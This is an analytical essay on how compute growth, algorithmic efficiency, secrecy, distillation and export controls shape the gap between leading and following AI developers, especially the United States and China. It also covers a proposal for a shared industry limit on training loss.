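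The time horizon has no maximum. With DeepMind's constants, a leader with 90 times the follower's effective compute has half the follower's reducible loss. If errors per step fall in proportion, the leader can complete tasks about twice as long. When the follower's horizon grows from one hour to ten, the leader's grows from two hours to twenty, and the difference rises from one hour to ten. On a test of five-minute tasks, the same two models would become almost indistinguishable. The ECI also has no maximum and rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the gap in points stays constant if the ratio of effective compute does and widens if that ratio grows.

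Whether followers catch up in practice therefore depends on what people want from a model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine a software engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours. Once cheap models almost always succeed at tasks of that length, this engineer gains little from a more expensive one. Another engineer, who wants to hand over the longest task possible, will keep paying for the best model. Similarly, export controls can only delay a rival from reaching a fixed level of ability, but they may preserve a lead in tasks where further improvement remains useful.

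The next improvement in a model can still be valuable even when larger budgets bring diminishing returns on a test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an older example in which raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of working programs from about 65% to 75%. A $1 billion model would reach only about 80%. CSET warns that even a small improvement may give a model a valuable or dangerous ability. The example is also a reason not to rely on scale alone, because users had already passed those scores by finding better ways to use existing models.

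In a direct contest, being slightly better can be worth almost as much as being far better. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of automated trading, where a tiny speed advantage can capture the profit, and court cases, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. An early leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage if switching products is expensive or its size lets it charge less.

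Board games show how the same improvement can end one contest and leave another unchanged. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human chess champion, so a larger computer adds nothing in that contest. But when two programs play each other, the result depends on their relative strength. Suppose that strength rises with the square root of compute, and that a player's chance of winning equals its share of the two players' combined strength. A program with ten times the compute is then 3.2 times as strong and wins 76% of games:

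3.2 ÷ (3.2 + 1) ≈ 0.76

The stronger program still wins 76% of games after both programs have improved a thousandfold, unless they get close to perfect play. Contests between countries could be more like these games than like an exam, though a better model doesn't guarantee victory. In cybersecurity, for example, attackers and defenders need different skills, and one side may have the easier job.

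### Large runs and secret methods

Shared discoveries don't necessarily help everyone equally, because some bring larger gains in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer in their small experiments. Suppose that new methods triple efficiency each year in the leader's large runs but only double it in the follower's smaller ones. With constant budgets, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need 3.3 years to match the leader's present model, instead of 2.1:

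ln 10 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 3.3

According to Fogelson and colleagues, this doesn't change the long-run result, because it has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's budget. On a test with a maximum score, the follower would still catch up eventually, but the delay could be long enough to matter in a competition between countries.

Secrecy also delays followers. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues observe that such methods now spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery. A leader that keeps its methods secret for a year gains a threefold advantage if efficiency triples each year, but only a 1.5-fold advantage if efficiency grows 1.5-fold each year. A slowdown therefore makes secrecy less valuable, unless the few remaining discoveries are large and hard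 for others to repeat.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much a developer's own methods matter. They compared the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, after accounting for training compute and release date. Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as a group of small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently as the same group. These figures include the benefit of better data and of learning from stronger models, so rivals may be able to buy or copy part of the advantage. Efficiency also varied within each company. Among the major developers, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom, even after accounting for differences between companies and release dates.

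At the frontier, compute mattered far more, accounting for roughly 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. By the study's estimates, the top models' training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry added a factor of only 7.5. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. However, their main analysis leaves out reasoning models and uses outside estimates of compute for several leading models. It puts GPT-4.5 at about 4e27 FLOP, 20 times the figure implied by a tenfold increase over GPT-4. With the lower figure, the top models' compute would have grown only about 250-fold. That is still far more than 7.5-fold, but it makes the share due to compute less certain. Compute remained the main factor both when the researchers left out the models with outside estimates and when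 they added ten reasoning models, though in the second case progress at the frontier depended on it less.

### Four possible outcomes

The table shows the wait and the gap for the earlier follower, which has a tenth of the leader's compute and methods that are four months old. The wait is the time until the follower can match the leader's present model, and the gap is the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's. Without a slowdown, both developers' compute grows fivefold a year and their efficiency triples each year. If growth in either compute or efficiency slows, it falls to 1.5-fold a year for both developers.

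| What slows | Wait | Gap | What happens to the leader's advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Algorithms | 15 months | 11× | Newer methods give the leader less of an edge, so its lead depends more on chips |
| Compute | 21 months | 14× | The leader keeps each ability to itself for longer, and secret methods matter more |
| Both | 36 months | 11× | The leader keeps its present abilities to itself longest but gains new ones slowly |
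| Neither | 12 months | 14× | The follower soon matches old abilities, while the leader keeps reaching new ones |

Methods may improve more slowly than the compute row implies. If many efficiency gains appear only in larger training runs, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the result would be closer to the row where both slow. The leader may have a larger advantage than the last row implies if its models speed up its research and it doesn't share them.

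An unequal slowdown could matter more than any difference between the rows. If a shortage of power or money cut the leader's compute growth to 1.5-fold a year while the follower's continued at fivefold, the follower would have as much compute as the leader in under two years:

ln 10 ÷ ln(5 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 1.9

If only the follower's compute growth slowed, the leader's tenfold advantage would become 33-fold after one year and 111-fold after two.

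## How far apart the United States and China are

On most broad measures, China's best public language models are five to eight months behind America's. Some published estimates put the gap near zero, mainly because they come from tests on which good and very good models score almost the same.

### The lag in months

Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. Up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. A later Epoch AI table of scores allows a similar comparison for newer models, up to June 2026.

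| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model to score at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6 months |
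| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

The scores are too imprecise for small differences to mean much. GLM-5.2's interval, for example, runs from 149.0 to 159.7. The gap also varies by company. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out four days after Kimi K2.6 and scored lower, so in April DeepSeek was more than eight months behind the United States, while China as a whole was five months behind.

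CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged DeepSeek's model to be about eight months behind and level with GPT-5. Like Epoch AI, it estimates task difficulty and model ability together. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible than the one based on DeepSeek's tests, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily train for.

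CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but a British estimate is similar. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed frontier models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

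All these lags are measured from public release dates, so they probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, but that figure is its author's personal estimate.

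The lag has shrunk since its 14-month peak, but not steadily. AISI's range fell between 2025 and 2026, whereas some ECI lags in the table are above the earlier seven-month average and others are below it. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier, a seven-month lag equals about 8 points. It equaled fewer before 2024, when the index rose more slowly.

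### Why the gap can look like 3%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the performance gap between the two countries "has effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the report put Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese model in March. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes that figure to Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one had 1,464.

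As on the ECI, the zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means little. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any contest, but it would cut the gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. On the usual scale for these ratings, a 39-point lead means that the American model wins about 56% of votes:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters therefore had almost no preference between the two models. Their votes are useful evidence about everyday conversation, but many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models. CAISI's scale works in much the same way, and on its harder tasks GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 460 points, which makes its odds of solving a given task about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 solves it 93% of the time.

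Averages of benchmark scores have a similar weakness because they can hide large differences on individual tests. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the gap was 6% in June 2026, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics tests where GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

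The sharpest disagreement about the gap came in July 2026, over Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind American models at attacking computer systems. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20. China can therefore be level with the United States in front-end coding and months behind in cybersecurity.

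### Open weights and nationality

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compare this with the three-month average in their October 2025 study, so by this measure the gap grew slightly.

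The average gap in score was 8 points, which would take seven months at 14 points a year, rather than four. Part of the difference is due to the frontier's unusually fast rise in early 2026, from 154.7 points in December to 161.3 in April. At that pace, 8 points take a little over five months. The rest may come from how Epoch AI matches the models, so the four-month figure is not directly comparable with the lags in the table.

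An open-weight lag measures how far open models trail the best models, regardless of which country made them. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps Qwen3.7-Max closed. In Epoch AI's June table, Qwen3.7-Max scored only half a point more than GLM-5.2, the best open model, so China's open-weight lag and its national lag were nearly the same. The two would diverge if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. If an American company took the open-weight lead, the open-weight lag would also shrink without China getting any closer to the United States.

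The open-weight lag matters most to countries without a leading laboratory, because it determines how soon they can run a model of a given ability on their own computers. There is little evidence on these countries' own models. France's Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier and DeepSeek's R1 four months earlier. Britain's position depends on how Google DeepMind's models are counted. Epoch AI's older table lists them under both the United States and the United Kingdom, and its newer one under the United States alone.

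### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on 20 January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI released o1. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day and that many people concluded China had caught up.

R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's ECI, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6), released in September 2024, and o1 (142.7). R1's lag therefore depends on how it is measured, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The lag is one month counting from o1, the next better model, and four months counting from o1-mini, the next worse one. A straight line between the two models' scores reaches R1's score in late October, which makes the lag about three months. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 still scored below o1 on the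 same index. Alibaba's Qwen3 passed o1 in July, seven months after o1's release.

DeepSeek's claim to have trained its model for $6 million also made the achievement look stranger than it was. Epoch AI estimates that V3, the base model for R1, took 3.4e24 FLOP. Suppose a chip performs 3.5e14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

3.4e24 ÷ 3.5e14 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.7 million hours

The chips for the run would then cost about $5.4 million. The claim is plausible for a single training run, but the figure leaves out salaries, experiments and failed attempts.

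Whether ordinary efficiency gains explain the low compute depends on the comparison. V3 took about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given ability falls 9-fold over the two years between GPT-4 and the March 2025 version of V3. That more than covers the saving, though V3 also scored 11 points higher. A comparison with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet requires much faster progress. V3 used an eighth of the compute estimated for that model and beat its score nine months later. Merely matching it would imply a 16-fold gain a year:

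8^(12/9) = 16

The compute figure for Claude is speculative, so this comparison proves little. But 16-fold a year is also the median rate MIRI found for catching up with existing abilities, so V3 may have been a normal case of a follower needing far less compute than the leader.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took only about 18% more compute than V3. DeepSeek knew from o1 that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, and that knowledge alone could have saved it many experiments. Whether it also trained on OpenAI's outputs is disputed. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs and disguised their access. Even if they did, nobody has shown publicly how much R1 gained from it. Ordinary progress can plausibly explain much of V3's efficiency, but the source of R1's further gain is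 still partly disputed.

### Chips and export controls

Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that ChinaTalk reports. The estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. From the past relation between compute and capability, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give America a lead of about 13 months. A simple check gives nearly the same answer. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the compute is about a year behind:

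ln 16 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.02

The United States tries to preserve this advantage through export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have found ways around them, including smuggling chips and using foreign cloud providers. Moonshot, for example, is accused of training partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to Heffernan.

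In November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported the latest change, tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months. Renting matters because a ban on sales does little to stop a company from training its models in another country's data centre.

Chinese laboratories have matched older American models despite having fewer chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a seventh of the compute estimated for GPT-5 and matched its ECI score eight and a half months later. But GPT-5 was no longer at the frontier by then, and a developer cannot take the lead just by imitating existing models efficiently.

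### Published methods and researchers

Epoch AI describes three ways for labs with little compute to keep up. They can invent better methods faster than their rivals, copy their rivals' methods, or train on the outputs of their rivals' models. Only the first could let them overtake the leader. Even then, the new methods have to help the smaller lab more than the larger one, because the gap in compute remains if both become equally more efficient.

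China has the researchers to invent its own methods. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, and 80,000 Hours says more and more of them are staying in China. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan argued that copying cannot fully explain China's progress, because American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. He noted that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at the 2022 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

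Published papers spread these innovations in both directions, so a Chinese discovery also helps American laboratories. Followers also save money by waiting. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers often sell practice tasks for reinforcement learning at far lower prices some months after the leaders first buy them. Researchers who change employers or return home carry unpublished knowledge too, but nobody has measured how many months of progress this is worth.

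### Distillation

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that many developers legitimately train one model on another's answers, for example to make smaller versions of their own models (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over adversarial distillation, in which a company copies a rival's abilities without permission.

Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a great deal of work. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's own strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The same article says American firms now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning. A follower that copies the resulting skills avoids part of that computation.

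Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of those exchanges. In September, Anthropic said five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

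These figures come from Anthropic's own investigations, and they count messages rather than how much ability a rival gained. An account of the dispute from Fudan University in Shanghai questions the accusers' motives. It points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded for the stated purpose of safety research, to coordinate against distillation. The newsletter Interconnected argued that small Chinese laboratories distil because they lack data, and that Anthropic had not caught the country's big technology companies doing it. If the accusation against Alibaba is true, it undercuts the second point.

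IFP estimates that America's compute should give it a 13-month lead, and that distillation lets China make up about 6.5 months of it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. These estimates should be treated with caution. The remaining 6.5 months almost exactly match the observed lag, so IFP's calculation includes no net gain from China's own inventions, published methods or cheaper data. If those also helped China catch up, distillation must contribute less than IFP estimates, or America's other advantages must be larger.

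A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect large-scale copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. If distillation shortens China's lag by six months and the measures keep working, the lag should grow noticeably in 2027. But Anthropic expects attackers to get around them, and resellers already offer access to Claude through foreign accounts. Code is especially hard to protect because a customer can see which files an agent edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can use the same tests to check its own model's work.

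### If algorithms slow down or speed up

Supporters of export controls could argue that chips would matter more if algorithmic progress stalled, because a follower would have to use more compute to make up for the missing efficiency gains. The table shows how long a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would take to match the leader's present model without distillation.

| Growth in follower's compute | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year |
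|---|---:|---:|
| Fivefold a year | 12 months | 17 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | 17 months | 25 months |

If controls cut the follower's yearly growth factor from 5 to 2.5, the wait would grow by about four months if algorithms improve quickly and by almost nine months if they improve slowly.

Opponents could reply that the follower will catch up anyway. A stalled leader has fewer new methods to keep secret, and even a much larger budget eventually adds little to scores on tests that have a maximum. Restrictions might also push Chinese laboratories towards more original work. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese researchers have doubts about relying on distillation, and suggests that American companies may regret cutting it off.

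If algorithmic progress speeds up, America's lead could lengthen because its laboratories can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research. Guarding secrets would also matter more. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a six-month head start on new methods would be worth about as much as tripling the leader's compute, so a leak would do the leader more harm. Chips would still matter, because America's 16-fold compute advantage would remain even if every method leaked.

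Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI and use export controls to defend their compute advantage. The company also benefits if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants American companies to slow development for safety, but says their lead over China limits how much they can slow down. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts".

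Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody can say how large a lead the United States would need before slowing down. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general benchmarks, yet Americans still describe China as catching up, often because of Chinese advantages that matter little for the most advanced models. If no lead is ever enough, the promise to slow down after getting further ahead has no practical effect.

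In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how the gap would change if America slowed. They divide China's abilities into those it developed itself and those it derived from America through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. ChinaTalk reasons similarly that if copying American models saves China six months, a six-month delay in American releases could leave the balance much the same, because China would lose six months of new models to copy.

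That argument weakens if the new defences against distillation succeed. China would fall further behind, but more of its remaining progress would be its own and would continue during an American slowdown. The United States would therefore enter the slowdown with a longer lead but lose it faster.

### A shared limit on loss

In his November post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes that developers slow down together by agreeing on limits based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He doesn't name a number for the first limit, but expects new transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. He also admits that publishing OpenAI's losses shows competitors where the company stands.

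One advantage of limiting loss rather than benchmark scores is that developers can measure loss before they decide how to turn a base model into a product. But a limit on loss alone would miss gains from post-training. It would have allowed the jump from GPT-4o to OpenAI's o3, which scored about 18 points higher on the ECI with practically the same loss. Pachocki acknowledges this, which is presumably why he also wants other measurements.

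Rivals would also have to agree on a common test. Microsoft's measurement on OpenAI's test set shows that two companies can use the same one. An inspector whom both sides trust would still have to keep the test text secret and make sure each company submitted its best model. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

Between countries, a common limit would cost the leader more than the follower. At the pace of OpenAI's loss in 2026, a seven-month lag is worth about 0.09:

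0.156 × 7/12 ≈ 0.09

If American companies stopped at 0.70, a Chinese laboratory at 0.79 could keep improving. Without new American models to copy, it might need more than seven months to reach 0.70, but it would eventually do so and end America's lead in pretraining. The United States might accept this if China then stopped too, and each government would need a way to check that the other had stopped. Without China's participation, American companies could still agree on a limit among themselves, but they would be under pressure to abandon it as the gap closed.

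Algorithmic progress would also make the limit harder to enforce over time. If efficiency triples every year, a loss that takes 1e27 FLOP to reach today will take about 1.1e26 in two years, within reach of many more developers. If progress stalled, the required compute would stay high, and governments could monitor a small number of very large data centres for violations.
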